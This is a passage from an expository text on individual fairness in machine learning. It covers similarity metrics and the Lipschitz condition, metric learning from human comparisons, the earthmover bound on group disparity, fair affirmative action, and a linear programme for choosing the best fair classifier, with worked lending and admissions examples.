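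Human judges might correct for what the data miss, but they have biases of their own, and Fleisher argues that consulting more of them won't necessarily help. Suppose 100 judges estimate the distance between two people, and their errors are random and independent. Averaging their answers cuts the typical error to a tenth of its size. But if all 100 place minority applicants 0.1 too far from equally qualified majority applicants, the average is also off by 0.1, and averaging 10,000 such answers wouldn't reduce the error. A classifier could then give equally qualified applicants chances of acceptance that differ by ten percentage points and still satisfy the fairness condition.

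Fleisher's remedy is to use group statistics alongside the metric, because a bias that looks harmless in any one pair may be obvious in the totals. Fleisher does not suggest eliminating human judgment, which every ethical theory relies on. Publishing the metric should also help somewhat, since people outside the panel can challenge it, although they may share the panel's prejudices.

### Disagreement, and values without a common scale

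Suppose a college finds that one group of applicants has lower test scores than another. Binns describes two conclusions its admissions panel might reach from the same scores. If the panel blames structural discrimination, it may decide that a score of 1500 in the first group is equivalent to 1600 in the second. If it thinks the gap reflects personal choices, it will treat those scores as 100 points apart.

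Friedler and colleagues add that people can disagree about the point in time at which to compare individuals. A college could compare applicants by their ability when they apply, their potential at birth, or the ability they would have had if everyone's class background had been equal. A gifted applicant from a poor school might be far from a well-taught one on the first comparison and very close on the third.

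Dwork and colleagues propose to handle disagreement about the metric through a political process of publishing, discussing and revising it. One advantage is that people can argue about a stated rule, which they can't do when a lender keeps its scoring system private. But the paper doesn't describe how a society would settle the argument, or which metric should apply in the meantime.

"Fairness through awareness" also raises the possibility of letting users of online services choose from a menu of metrics, each protecting a different set of attributes. It leaves open whether applying different metrics to different users makes sense. The Lipschitz condition gives some reason for doubt because it applies to pairs of people. If one user's metric puts the two of them 0.01 apart and the other's puts them 0.5 apart, a website must use the smaller distance to satisfy both. Each user's choice would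 therefore restrict how the site treats everybody else.

Fleisher's most ambitious objection is that for many tasks no accurate metric can exist, because the values involved have no common measure. Bridget and Claire apply to a university with the same grades and SAT score, 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, but the committee still can't decide, which seems reasonable.

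A third applicant, Alice, is ideal. Fleisher reasons that Bridget and Claire must be equally far from Alice, since the committee could not choose between them. The same goes for Bridget and the retested Claire. But the retest clearly improved Claire's application, so it must have moved her closer to Alice. No set of distances can meet all these requirements, because Claire's distance from Alice would have to shrink after the retest and still equal Bridget's.

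The argument assumes that if the committee has no preference, the distances must be equal, but the definition of individual fairness doesn't require this. A similarity metric need not rank anyone. It could put Bridget and the original Claire each at 0.30 from Alice, and the retested Claire at 0.29, while the committee sees no reason in a difference of 0.01 to prefer either applicant. Fleisher's example does expose a narrower problem. Somebody has to assign a number to the distance between a volunteer and a prize-winner, and if charity and scholarship have no common measure, that number will be partly arbitrary. Fleisher suggests replacing the metric with a partial ordering of who is more similar to whom, but admits that this would constrain decisions less, because an ordering doesn't record how large the differences are.

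### Choosing a metric to get a result

A party that controls the metric can make the condition as strict or as loose as it likes. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, examines the extremes. If every distance is 0, a classifier must give everyone the same chances. If the distance between any two different people is 1, every classifier passes under total variation, which never exceeds 1, including a classifier that rejects the whole minority and accepts everybody else. The log-ratio distance is stricter, since a distance of 1 still prevents one person's chance from being more than about 2.7 times another's, but a manipulator could set larger distances.

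The choice of recorded features matters as much. If the data contains only one yes/no feature, it divides people into two groups, and everyone in the same group must have the same chances. No two people are identical once the data includes fingerprints or DNA, and a metric that gives full weight to such differences can justify treating any two people differently.

Räz argues that this doesn't happen only with absurd metrics. One modest requirement is that people with exactly the same probability of defaulting on a loan must receive the same prediction. Räz uses the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem from statistics to argue that detailed personal data usually can't be condensed into a much coarser grouping without losing information about default. If lenders keep detailed records, very few people will share exactly the same probability, so the requirement will apply to very few pairs. Metrics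 with intermediate distances are stricter, to a degree that depends on how much weight they give to features that set individuals apart.

Binns and Räz disagree about whether individual fairness can truly treat people as individuals. Binns says it cannot, because anyone with the same recorded features gets the same outcome. Räz replies that sufficiently rich features make every person a separate case. But if every person is a separate case, individual fairness no longer rules anything out.

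The 2012 paper's safeguard is that the metric comes from outside the vendor and anybody can read it. This should stop a metric with a 1 in every entry, but it may not stop a subtler one. For example, two people who differ by only 0.05 on each of 100 features are 0.5 apart in straight-line distance, and a reader who checked the features one by one might find nothing suspicious.

Räz also shows that a vendor can do harm without changing the metric. Suppose a scoring rule for job applicants is individually fair, and the vendor then "folds" the scale between 60 and 70. Scores below 60 stay the same, the order of scores from 60 to 70 is reversed, and scores above 70 fall by 20.

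| Original score | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after the fold | 55 | 60 | 55 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

Folding never moves two scores further apart, so the folded rule satisfies the same condition. If most minority applicants scored between 60 and 70, the best of them now rank below the weakest. This is close to the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues expected their definition to prevent. The attack works only if a group is concentrated in one part of the scale and the vendor is willing to misjudge everyone who scores above that part. Requiring the scores to keep their original order would block it.

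Räz's own ideal, "Leibniz fairness", uses no metric. People with unlimited resources would decide directly what chances each individual should have, taking into account merit, group membership and anything else relevant. This leaves no room for manipulation, but the deliberation has to start again whenever someone new applies, because the earlier decisions don't cover them.

### Asking people who is similar to whom

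Dwork and colleagues sketch two ways of building a metric, without carrying out either. The first starts with distances within the general population, meaning everyone outside the protected group. They think machine learning may be good enough to estimate these distances, and those within the protected group, but that comparisons between the two groups may need human insight. They propose using expert knowledge of both groups to match each member of the protected group to a counterpart in the general population. In the earlier student example, an expert would match a talented minority engineer to a talented majority economist. Computer scientists call this kind of problem metric labelling and have approximation algorithms for it.

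The second proposal is to put pairs of people before an expert panel and ask for the distance between them. Experts are expensive, so Dwork and colleagues want to reconstruct the correct metric d* from as few answers as possible. They measure success by distortion, the largest factor by which any estimated distance is too high or too low:

max over x, y of max{ d(x,y)/d*(x,y), d*(x,y)/d(x,y) } ≤ C

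If C is 2, a true distance of 0.1 may come out anywhere between 0.05 and 0.2. They leave open how many questions this would take, but note a resemblance to spanners, which are compact summaries of all the distances in a metric. Some existing constructions might work if the panel accepted that a certain fraction of the distances would be badly wrong. Which distances were wrong would matter for fairness, because the effects of a distance that is too small can spread far.

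Few experts could say with confidence whether two loan applicants are 0.12 or 0.17 apart. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2020), Christina Ilvento relies mainly on an easier question, in which a human arbiter judges whether one person is more similar to a second or to a third. Her method combines these comparisons with a small number of questions that ask for an actual distance, according to *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The distances are needed because comparisons can rank people by how far they are from one person but can't show whether the nearest is 0.01 or 0.4 away. However, the method requires every comparison to be correct, and Fleisher notes that Ilvento herself worried whether people could answer such difficult questions accurately.

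Other researchers ask for judgments about decisions instead of people. Gillen and co-authors (2018) assume an arbiter who can identify which of an algorithm's decisions were unfair, and their algorithm learns from this feedback as it runs. Jung and co-authors (2019) ask whether one person should be treated better than another, without constructing a metric. Another approach, metric multifairness, needs only a small number of known distances but gives a weaker guarantee.

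### The Mahalanobis distance

A list of distances between known people says nothing about the next applicant. Binns names this as a second obstacle, after the difficulty of obtaining the distances at all. Mukherjee and co-authors avoid it in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) by learning a formula that applies to anyone whose features are known. The formula is a Mahalanobis distance:

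d(x, y) = √( (x − y)ᵀ K (x − y) )

Here x and y are the two people's features written as lists of numbers, and K is a matrix with a row and a column for each feature. K must be positive semi-definite, which keeps the quantity under the square root from being negative. Learning the metric means finding K. With 20 features, that means finding 210 separate numbers, however many people there are.

The diagonal entries of K set how much each feature counts by itself. If K has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, the formula gives ordinary straight-line distance, and if a feature's whole row and column are 0, that feature has no effect. The other entries allow one feature to offset another. Suppose each applicant has two features, an exam score in hundreds of points and a marker that is 1 for someone who sat the exam in a second language and 0 for everyone else. If all four entries of K are 1,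 the formula adds the score difference to the marker difference and takes the absolute value of the sum. An applicant who scored 1500 in a second language and one who scored 1600 in a first language differ by −1 on the score and +1 on the marker, so the distance between them is 0. Two first-language applicants with scores of 1500 and 1600 are at distance 1. A two-by-two matrix can therefore represent Binns's point about the second-language candidate, with the handicap set at 100 points.

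Fleisher lists the kinds of information that Mukherjee and co-authors use to learn K. People can give feedback, pick out groups of similar individuals from the training data, or write fictional examples that deserve the same treatment as real ones. An arbiter who puts two people in the same group only has to judge that they are comparable, without putting a number on how far apart they are. If people within many of these groups differ in neighbourhood but hardly at all in repayment history, K should give neighbourhood little weight.

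The formula always satisfies the triangle inequality, so the theorems that require it apply. Its weakness is that K is the same for everyone, so a gap of 100 points counts equally at 900 and at 1500. If arbiters believe the gap matters more for weaker applicants, no choice of K can express this unless somebody adds a feature designed for the purpose.

### Learning from comparisons that may be wrong

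Olson and colleagues combine the Mahalanobis distance with three-person comparisons, and they don't require the arbiters to be right every time. They assume that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of noisy comparisons from 1952. When an arbiter has to say whether person i is more similar to j or to k, the model gives

Pr(the arbiter picks j) = exp(d²(i,k)) / ( exp(d²(i,j)) + exp(d²(i,k)) )

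If j and k are equally far from i, the arbiter is equally likely to pick either. If the squared distances are 1 to j and 3 to k, the arbiter correctly picks j about 88% of the time. Mistakes become rarer as the gap between the squared distances grows, which is plausible for arbiters who are honestly trying to answer correctly.

The algorithm has two stages because starting from a random matrix and improving it step by step can fail. The function that measures how well a matrix explains the answers is well-behaved only near the correct solution. Olson and colleagues therefore first roughly estimate all the pairwise distances from the pattern of answers, and derive a starting matrix from that estimate. They then apply gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the matrix in the direction that most improves the fit. They prove that with n people and T steps, the error in K is at most a constant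 times e^(−T) + 1/n. The first term soon becomes negligible, after which only a larger sample of people reduces the bound.

The proof assumes that a fixed share of all possible comparisons has been answered, which is a lot of work for human arbiters. In the experiments on synthetic data, half of the possible triplets for 120 people requires roughly 840,000 answers. Olson and colleagues simulated all the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, using a random "true" matrix for each dataset, instead of collecting them from people. They did this for the synthetic data and for real records on employment, credit card default and diabetes. The estimates approached the true matrix quickly in every case.

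They then trained a neural network on each dataset to be individually fair under the estimated metric and checked it against the true one. Their measure compares the network's error on a person with its error on a similar person chosen to make that error large, so a value not much above 1 indicates fairness. All the values were between 0.996 and 1.007, and switching from the estimated metric to the true one changed them by at most 0.6%. So small errors in K do little harm to the final classifier. The experiments don't test whether real arbiters make mistakes in the way the model assumes.

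That assumption matters because of Fleisher's worry about shared bias. In the Bradley–Terry model, arbiters err at random around a single correct metric. If they all place minority applicants slightly too far from comparable majority applicants, and the resulting biased metric can be written as a Mahalanobis distance, the algorithm will converge to the biased metric with the same guarantee.

The learned distances also lack the scale that the Lipschitz condition needs. In this model, their scale comes from how consistently arbiters answer. If one person's squared distance is larger than another's by 2, arbiters choose the nearer person 88% of the time. The Lipschitz condition needs a scale on which a distance of 0.1 allows two people's chances of a loan to differ by up to ten percentage points. The arbiters' comparisons don't determine how to convert one scale to the other, so a regulator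 who had learned K perfectly would still have to choose the Lipschitz constant L.

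## When fairness to individuals produces equal outcomes for groups

A similarity metric compares individuals, but it also limits how far apart the outcomes of two groups can be. If almost everyone in one group has a close counterpart in the other, a classifier that treats close people alike can't treat the groups very differently. Dwork and colleagues showed how to calculate this limit, so a regulator with a metric can find the largest possible gap between two groups before anyone builds a classifier.

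Call the groups S and T. For a decision with two outcomes, let p(x) be person x's chance of one of them, such as a loan, and let p_S and p_T be the average chances in the two groups. The bias is the largest gap that any individually fair classifier can produce:

bias(S, T) = max ( p_S − p_T )

Bias here depends only on the metric, the outcome distance and who is in each group, whereas in everyday speech it is a fault in a decision-maker. If the bias is 0.05, no fair classifier can favour either group by more than five percentage points. If it is 0.8, at least one fair classifier has an 80-point gap, although others, such as the weighted coin, have none.

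This definition needs only two outcomes, even when a tracking company sorts people into 66 segments. Suppose the segments that members of S enter more often than members of T are merged into one outcome, and the rest into another. The classifier stays fair because merging is a form of further processing, and the gap on the first merged outcome equals the total variation distance between the two groups' average chances. So no fair classifier with 66 outcomes can have a larger gap than the largest one possible with two.

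Dwork and colleagues also state that when the gap between two groups is small, an outcome reveals little about which group a person belongs to. This is true when parity is exact and the groups are the same size, but it can fail for rare outcomes when parity is only approximate. If 1% of S and nobody in T sees an advertisement, the rates differ by only one percentage point, but everyone who sees it belongs to S.

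### The earthmover distance

Imagine one unit of soil spread evenly over the members of S, and holes of the same total size spread evenly over the members of T. The earthmover distance, which mathematicians also call the Wasserstein distance, is the least work needed to fill the holes, where work is the amount of soil multiplied by the distance it travels:

d_EM(S, T) = min Σ h(x,y) d(x,y)

Here h(x,y) is the amount moved from person x to person y. The amounts leaving x must add up to x's share of S, and the amounts arriving at y must add up to y's share of T.

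Suppose S consists of two loan applicants with scores of 50 and 60, T consists of two with scores of 60 and 80, and the distance between applicants is the difference in their scores divided by 100. Each person in S holds half a unit of soil. If one half moves from 50 to 60 and the other from 60 to 80, the amount moved times the distance adds up to ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.15, and no other plan gives a smaller total. Now suppose a bank sets each applicant's percentage chance of approval equal to their score. This is individually fair, and the average chance is 55% in S and 70% in T, so the gap is also 0.15.

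The two numbers agree because of a theorem in the 2012 paper. If the outcome distance is total variation and the metric obeys the triangle inequality, then

bias(S, T) ≤ d_EM(S, T)

and the two sides are equal whenever no distance between people is greater than 1.

The upper bound has a short proof. Take any plan h for moving the soil. The amounts leaving each person x add up to x's share of S, so weighting p(x) by h and adding everything up gives p_S. Weighting p(y) in the same way gives p_T. Therefore

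p_S − p_T = Σ h(x,y) ( p(x) − p(y) ) ≤ Σ h(x,y) d(x,y)

The last step is to apply the Lipschitz condition to each pair in the plan, which probability theorists call a coupling. This bounds the difference between the groups' outcomes by the average distance between paired people. The bound holds for every plan, so the difference is at most the smallest average distance any plan can achieve, which is the earthmover distance. If a regulator relaxes the condition to L·d(x,y), the same argument gives a bound of L times the earthmover distance, so the choice of L also limits how unequal the groups' outcomes can be.

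Equality also requires a fair classifier whose gap is as large as the least work needed to move the soil, where work is amount times distance. Dwork and colleagues prove that one exists using linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the constraints are weighted sums too. Finding the bias is a linear programme in which the unknowns are people's chances and each ordered pair supplies a constraint, p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x,y). Every linear programme has a dual, with one unknown for each of these constraints, and under mild conditions the two have the same best value. In this dual, the unknowns are the amounts of soil to move between pairs of people, and the aim is to minimise the total work.

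Unlike the earthmover problem, the dual allows soil to travel between two people through others, but by the triangle inequality a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The proof also has to drop the rule that chances cannot exceed 1. If all distances are at most 1, this does not change the result, because everyone's chance can be lowered by the same amount until the smallest is 0. That leaves the gap between the groups unchanged and the largest chance no higher than 1.

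Both conditions are necessary for the bias to equal the earthmover distance. In the earlier table with Ann, Bea and Cal, the direct distance from Ann to Cal was 0.9, but the route through Bea was only 0.2. If Ann is the only member of S and Cal the only member of T, the earthmover distance is 0.9 and the bias is 0.2. If each group instead has one member and the two people are at distance 3, the earthmover distance is 3, but their chances can't differ by more than 1. A regulator can fix both problems by replacing each distance with the length of the shortest route and then capping the results at 1. Under total variation, neither change affects which classifiers are fair.

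For the log-ratio distance, Dwork and colleagues prove only the upper bound, which holds because any classifier that is fair under this distance is also fair under total variation. They leave an exact characterisation as an open question. The bound can be quite loose. For two people at distance 0.1, it allows a gap of ten percentage points, but the log-ratio condition never allows more than about five.

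The theorem can also be used to identify which attributes a metric protects. If the earthmover distance between women and men is 0.03, no fair classifier can produce a gap of more than three percentage points between their outcome rates, even if other features in its data reveal sex perfectly. But this limit applies only to the two groups compared. Women over 60 may be much further from men over 60 than women are from men overall, and a regulator would have to calculate that distance separately.

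### The credit example

The population split by credit score, which appeared earlier as an example of what the Lipschitz condition permits, has a large earthmover distance. Its 1,000 people fall into two clusters:

| | Low-score cluster | High-score cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Minority S (100 people) | 90 | 10 |
| Majority T (900 people) | 90 | 810 |

Suppose the distance between two people is 0 if they are in the same cluster and 1 if they are not. The low-score cluster contains 0.9 of S but only 0.1 of T. To turn the distribution of S into that of T, 0.8 of it must move a distance of 1 to the high-score cluster, and the rest moves a distance of 0. The earthmover distance is therefore 0.8, so a fair classifier may give the two groups outcome rates that differ by up to 80 percentage points.

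A bank reaches this limit if it shows the whole high-score cluster a loan offer with good terms and shows everyone else an offer with worse terms. Then 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority see the better offer. Dwork and colleagues grant that this seems fair in one respect, because people better able to repay see a more attractive product.

The log-ratio distance is stricter here. If the clusters are at distance 1, their chances of seeing the better offer can be no further apart than about 73% and 27%, which limits the gap between the groups to 37 points. But the paper describes the clusters as very far apart, and at a log-ratio distance of 5 the limit rises to 79 points.

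### Adding a parity rule, or leaving it out

Suppose the regulator finds an 80-point gap unacceptable and requires statistical parity as well as the Lipschitz condition. Everyone in a cluster must have the same chance of seeing the better offer. Call this chance p in the low-score cluster and q in the high-score one. Parity then requires

0.9p + 0.1q = 0.1p + 0.9q

which is true only if p = q. Treatment becomes identical for all 1,000 people. The bank can show everyone the better offer, show it to nobody, or use the same lottery for all, but it can no longer use credit scores. Allowing a small gap helps only a little. If the groups' rates may differ by eight points, the clusters' chances may differ by ten.

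A lottery of this kind satisfies both standards, but Xu and Strohmer (2024) argue in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* that it is neither useful nor fair, because it ignores people's qualifications. They therefore ask whether the most accurate predictions that satisfy parity can also satisfy the Lipschitz condition. They start with a model's existing predictions and look for the smallest change, measured by squared error, that gives both groups the same distribution.

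One of their examples is a college that predicts students' grades. Suppose it has equal numbers of men and women, and the predicted grade average at every rank is 0.4 higher for women than for men. The smallest change that achieves parity raises every man's prediction by 0.2 and lowers every woman's by 0.2. If a man and a woman both had a prediction of 3.2, his becomes 3.4 and hers becomes 3.0.

If the college measures similarity by the original predictions, the distance between these two students is 0, so no Lipschitz constant allows a gap of 0.4 between them. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, use the same reasoning to explain why the two standards conflict. Xu and Strohmer prove a general version under mild assumptions. They show that unless the predictions already satisfy parity, neither the best parity-satisfying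 predictions nor any optimal compromise between accuracy and parity meets the Lipschitz condition, however large L is. They also find that some of the optimal compromises satisfy a looser rule, which requires people closer than one threshold to receive predictions within a second, larger threshold of each other.

*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) reports a test of the conflict on Adult, a public dataset of census records. Zhou applied a standard method for reducing differences between groups and found it difficult to achieve both kinds of fairness when the groups were very different, especially when they differed in their averages rather than their spread. This fits the theorem, because when people differ along a single scale, the earthmover distance between two groups is at least the difference between their averages.

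If the regulator does not require parity, the hostile vendor from the earlier example can still drive away most of the minority with its insulting advertisement. The bias is equally large whether the vendor shows the low-score cluster a reasonable offer or a hostile one. A large earthmover distance therefore means that a vendor could use the segments against a group, but it is not evidence that any vendor is doing so.

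### Fair affirmative action

Dwork and colleagues propose a third option, fair affirmative action. It requires parity between the groups and the Lipschitz condition within each group, but relaxes the condition for pairs with one person in S and one in T. They argue that this suits preferential treatment, which treats members of the two groups differently. It also makes sense if the distances between people in different groups are less reliable than those between people in the same group.

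The method begins by giving each member of S a random counterpart in T. Let m_x(y) be the probability that x's counterpart is y. The data owner chooses these probabilities to minimise the average distance between people and their counterparts,

average over x in S of Σ m_x(y) d(x,y)

under two restrictions. Similar members of S must have similar chances of each counterpart, as the Lipschitz condition requires. The counterparts must also be spread evenly over T, up to a total variation distance of ε, a tolerance that the regulator can set to 0. This is the earthmover problem with an extra fairness condition inside S.

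Next, the data owner finds the best fair classifier for T alone. To account for the vendor's interest in S as well, it replaces the loss ℓ(y,a), the cost to the vendor of giving person y outcome a, with

ℓ′(y,a) = ℓ(y,a) + Σ m_x(y) ℓ(x,a)

where the sum runs over the members of S. Each person in T now also stands in for the members of S who may be matched to that person. Adding ℓ′ over T gives the vendor's total loss on both groups, so the minority's suitability for each outcome still counts. Finally, each member of S draws a counterpart and gets an outcome using the counterpart's chances.

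In the credit example with ε = 0, the ten high-score minority members all get high-score counterparts. The 90 low-score members are at distance 0 from one another, so they must all have the same probability of getting each counterpart. To spread the counterparts evenly over T, each low-score member must get a high-score counterpart with probability 8/9 and a low-score one with probability 1/9.

The 810 high-score majority members now stand in for about 80 low-score minority members and the ten high-score ones. The bank will still want to show this cluster the better offer unless its loss from showing it to a low-score person is more than about ten times its gain from showing it to a high-score one. The table compares the resulting chances of seeing the better offer with those under the other two approaches.

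| | Lipschitz condition only | Lipschitz condition and parity | Fair affirmative action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, low score | 0% | same for everyone | 89% |
| Majority, low score | 0% | same for everyone | 0% |
| Minority, high score | 100% | same for everyone | 100% |
| Majority, high score | 100% | same for everyone | 100% |
| Minority average | 10% | same for everyone | 90% |
| Majority average | 90% | same for everyone | 90% |

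The hostile vendor also loses its weapon, since an insulting offer to the low segment would now reach 10% of each group.

Dwork and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.1 that the method achieves parity up to ε and satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every pair within S and every pair within T. The linear programme enforces the condition within T. Parity and the condition within S follow because turning counterparts into outcomes is further processing, which can't increase the differences between two people or two groups.

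When the outcome distance is total variation, Proposition 4.2 limits how far the Lipschitz condition can fail between the groups on average. For each member x of S, let y be the person in T for whom the condition fails by the largest amount, and call that amount the excess. The average excess over S is at most the average distance to a counterpart in the first step. Suppose x's counterpart is z. Both z and y belong to T, so their chances differ by at most d(z,y), which by the triangle inequality is at most d(x,y) + d(x,z). The excess is therefore at most d(x,z), the distance from x to the counterpart.

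In the credit example, the guarantee is weak. A low-score minority member has an 89% chance of the better offer and a low-score majority member has none, although the distance between them is 0. The excess is 8/9 for 90 of the 100 minority members and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.8, exactly the limit in Proposition 4.2. If the groups were closer together, the limit would be lower, but there would also be less need for the method. Parity disadvantages the low-score majority members, who can make the kind of complaint Binns describes in a hiring example, where an employer adjusts its model to stop it favouring men and a man who doesn't get an interview points to women with very similar qualifications who did.

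A simpler method would require parity but apply the Lipschitz condition only within each group. That would again allow the self-fulfilling prophecy. In the credit example, the bank could show the better offer to all 90 low-score minority members and to none of the ten high-score ones. Then 90% of the minority would see it, as parity requires, and the two clusters are far enough apart for the Lipschitz condition to hold within the minority. The first step of fair affirmative action prevents this, because the matching with the smallest total distance gives the high-score minority members high-score counterparts.

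Dwork and colleagues also allow the second step to use the original loss ℓ, which leaves out the vendor's opinion about S. A vendor might ask for this because it has done no market research on the minority, or a law might require it because of past discrimination. In the credit example, the bank's fear of defaults among low-score minority members would then not affect who sees the better offer.

Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fairness Through Matching* that any model that achieves exact parity, meaning the same distribution of predictions in both groups, implicitly pairs people across the groups and gives each pair the same prediction. The bank's abusive rule pairs the best minority applicants with the worst majority ones. Kim and colleagues let the designer choose the pairing, then train a model to give the people in each pair similar predictions. In their experiments, pairing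 people with similar characteristics produced fairer results for subgroups, and taking outcomes into account as well gave more accurate predictions. They warn that a badly chosen pairing can still lead to an unreasonable model that satisfies parity.

The 2012 method handles one protected group, and Dwork and colleagues expect it to extend fairly easily to several groups that don't overlap. They leave overlapping groups for future work. A black woman, for example, might have one set of counterparts among men and another among white applicants, and the two sets could lead to different decisions about her.

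### Adjusting the metric instead

A regulator could also change the distances until the Lipschitz condition alone produces parity. Dwork and colleagues connect this idea to one philosophy behind affirmative action, the view that a metric may not reflect potential that people had no chance to develop. On this view, one of the strongest members of S should count as similar to one of the strongest members of T, even if their records differ. The distances within each group can stay the same, except perhaps for a change of scale. The regulator then looks for the metric closest to the original that makes the earthmover distance between the groups small.

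In the credit example, the regulator could decide that a low score in the minority shows the same creditworthiness as a high score in the majority. It would set the distance between those two sets of people to 0 and every other distance between the groups to 1. The earthmover distance would fall from 0.8 to 0.1, so no fair classifier could produce a gap of more than ten percentage points. Showing the better offer to low-score minority members but not to low-score majority members would also become fair, because the two sets of people would no longer count as similar.

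The new metric can produce a small earthmover distance without being sensible. The regulator could reduce the distance to 0 by also treating the ten high-score minority members as identical to the low-score majority members, but this would repeat the mistake in the bank's abusive rule. Only the requirement to stay close to the original metric discourages this choice, and Dwork and colleagues leave open how to measure closeness.

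Xu and Strohmer describe a choice between absolute and relative similarity. Absolute similarity compares people by their position in the whole population, and relative similarity by their position within their own group. In the grade example, the man and the woman with predictions of 3.2 are similar in absolute terms. In relative terms, the man is similar to a woman with a prediction of 3.6, and the adjustment gives both of them 3.4.

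Binns concludes that the conflict between individual and group fairness comes from unstated assumptions rather than opposing principles. As with the admissions panel's test scores, the answer depends on why the groups differ. If the employer blames unequal opportunities, the women who got interviews were not similar to the man who complained. If it considers the differences fair, it has little reason to require parity. An employer that is sure of its explanation therefore faces no conflict. One that thinks unequal opportunities explain only part of the gap must still decide how much to correct. The earthmover distance can't determine that amount, because the distance depends on the metric the employer has chosen.

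## Choosing the best fair classifier with a linear programme

A metric excludes some classifiers but leaves many others, from the weighted coin to rules that favour the best applicants as strongly as the distances allow. Dwork and colleagues choose the fair classifier with the lowest expected loss to the vendor and show that linear programming can find it.

Linear programming finds the values of unknown numbers that make a weighted sum of them as large or as small as possible, while keeping other weighted sums of them within limits. It was also used to find the largest possible gap between two groups.

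### The fairness linear programme

Here the unknowns are people's chances. Let p(x,a) be the probability that person x gets outcome a, so that a complete list of these numbers is a classifier, and let ℓ(x,a) be the vendor's loss, as before. For n people, the fairness linear programme is:

minimise (1/n) Σ p(x,a) ℓ(x,a), summed over all people x and outcomes a

subject to

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x,y) for every pair x, y

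Σ p(x,a) = 1 for every person x, summed over the outcomes a

p(x,a) ≥ 0 for every x and a

The programme minimises the vendor's expected loss, averaged over everyone. Dividing by n doesn't affect which classifier is best, and de Raaij's Harvard lecture notes, *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), leave it out. The programme always has a solution, since the weighted coin satisfies every constraint.

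The vendor supplies the losses before the calculation starts, so the expected loss is a weighted sum of the unknowns. The rules that each person's chances add up to 1 and never fall below 0 are linear too. Only the Lipschitz condition has to be rewritten in linear form, because total variation contains absolute values and the log-ratio distance contains logarithms.

### Turning the outcome distances into inequalities

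The log-ratio distance is the easier of the two, because its limit on the ratio between two people's chances is already a linear inequality:

p(x,a) ≤ e^d(x,y) · p(y,a)

for every outcome a, and the same with x and y swapped. The logarithm has gone, and e^d(x,y) is a fixed number once the metric is known.

Under total variation, a decision with two outcomes needs only the constraints used earlier to find the bias, p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x,y) for each ordered pair, where p(x) is x's chance of a loan. With more outcomes, the absolute differences have to be added up. de Raaij does this by giving each pair of people an extra unknown t(x,y,a) for each outcome, with three requirements:

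t(x,y,a) ≥ p(x,a) − p(y,a)

t(x,y,a) ≥ p(y,a) − p(x,a)

½ Σ t(x,y,a) ≤ d(x,y), summed over the outcomes a

Each t must be at least as large as the difference it stands for, so if half the sum of the t's is within the limit, the total variation distance is too. Conversely, if two people's chances are fair, setting each t equal to its difference satisfies all three requirements. In the earlier example with two visitors and three market segments, the t's can be 0.1, 0 and 0.1.

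The extra unknowns greatly reduce the number of inequalities needed. Total variation is also the largest gap, over all possible sets of outcomes, between two people's chances of getting an outcome in the set. A programmer could therefore drop the t's and write one inequality for each set, but 66 market segments form more than 70 billion billion sets.

### Three loan applicants

Suppose a bank has three applicants, A, B and C. The distance between A and B is 0.10, between B and C 0.20, and between A and C 0.25. The bank expects to gain 1 by approving A and to lose 0.2 by approving B and 0.5 by approving C, in whatever unit it measures profit. Rejecting anyone is worth 0. A gain is a negative loss, so minimising the expected loss means maximising

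p(A) − 0.2 p(B) − 0.5 p(C)

Without the Lipschitz condition, the bank would approve A, reject the other two and gain 1. Under total variation, the best fair classifier approves A with probability 1, B with probability 0.90 and C with probability 0.75. These probabilities differ by 0.10 for A and B, 0.15 for B and C, and 0.25 for A and C, all within the limits. The bank's expected gain is 1 − 0.18 − 0.375 = 0.445.

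To check that no fair classifier does better, rewrite the gain in terms of the gaps that the metric limits:

p(A) − 0.2 p(B) − 0.5 p(C) = 0.2 [p(A) − p(B)] + 0.5 [p(A) − p(C)] + 0.3 p(A)

The first bracket can't exceed 0.10, the second can't exceed 0.25, and p(A) can't exceed 1. The total is therefore at most 0.02 + 0.125 + 0.3 = 0.445. Only one set of chances reaches this limit, because all three quantities must take their largest values.

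Now suppose the bank learns that C is a worse risk than it thought, and that approving C would lose 0.9. The same method gives

p(A) − 0.2 p(B) − 0.9 p(C) = 0.2 [p(A) − p(B)] + 0.8 [p(A) − p(C)] − 0.1 p(C)

The last term is at most 0, so the total is at most 0.02 + 0.2 = 0.22. The total reaches 0.22 only if C's chance is 0, which makes A's chance 0.25 and B's 0.15.

The multipliers in these checks also show how much the bank would gain from a small increase in each distance. In the first case, the multiplier on the gap between A and C is 0.5, so if the regulator raised that distance from 0.25 to 0.26, the bank would gain 0.005. Raising the distance between B and C would gain the bank nothing, because their chances differ by only 0.15 and the metric already permits 0.20. A vendor lobbying over the metric will care most about the distances with large multipliers, which a regulator can also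 calculate.

Under the log-ratio distance, the same metric gives different answers. If A has no chance of rejection, nobody else may have one either. When approving C loses 0.5, the bank's best choice is to approve all three, for a gain of 0.3. When approving C loses 0.9, the best approval chances are about 56% for A, 52% for B and 44% for C, and the gain falls to about 0.065, slightly better than rejecting everyone.

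### A fixed limit and a free choice of loss

Dwork and colleagues call the Lipschitz condition a hard constraint, which the vendor can't violate however much it would gain. The loss may be any function of the person and the outcome, and the vendor, the data owner or both together may define it. If the bank multiplied all its gains and losses by 1,000, the best fair chances for A, B and C would stay the same.

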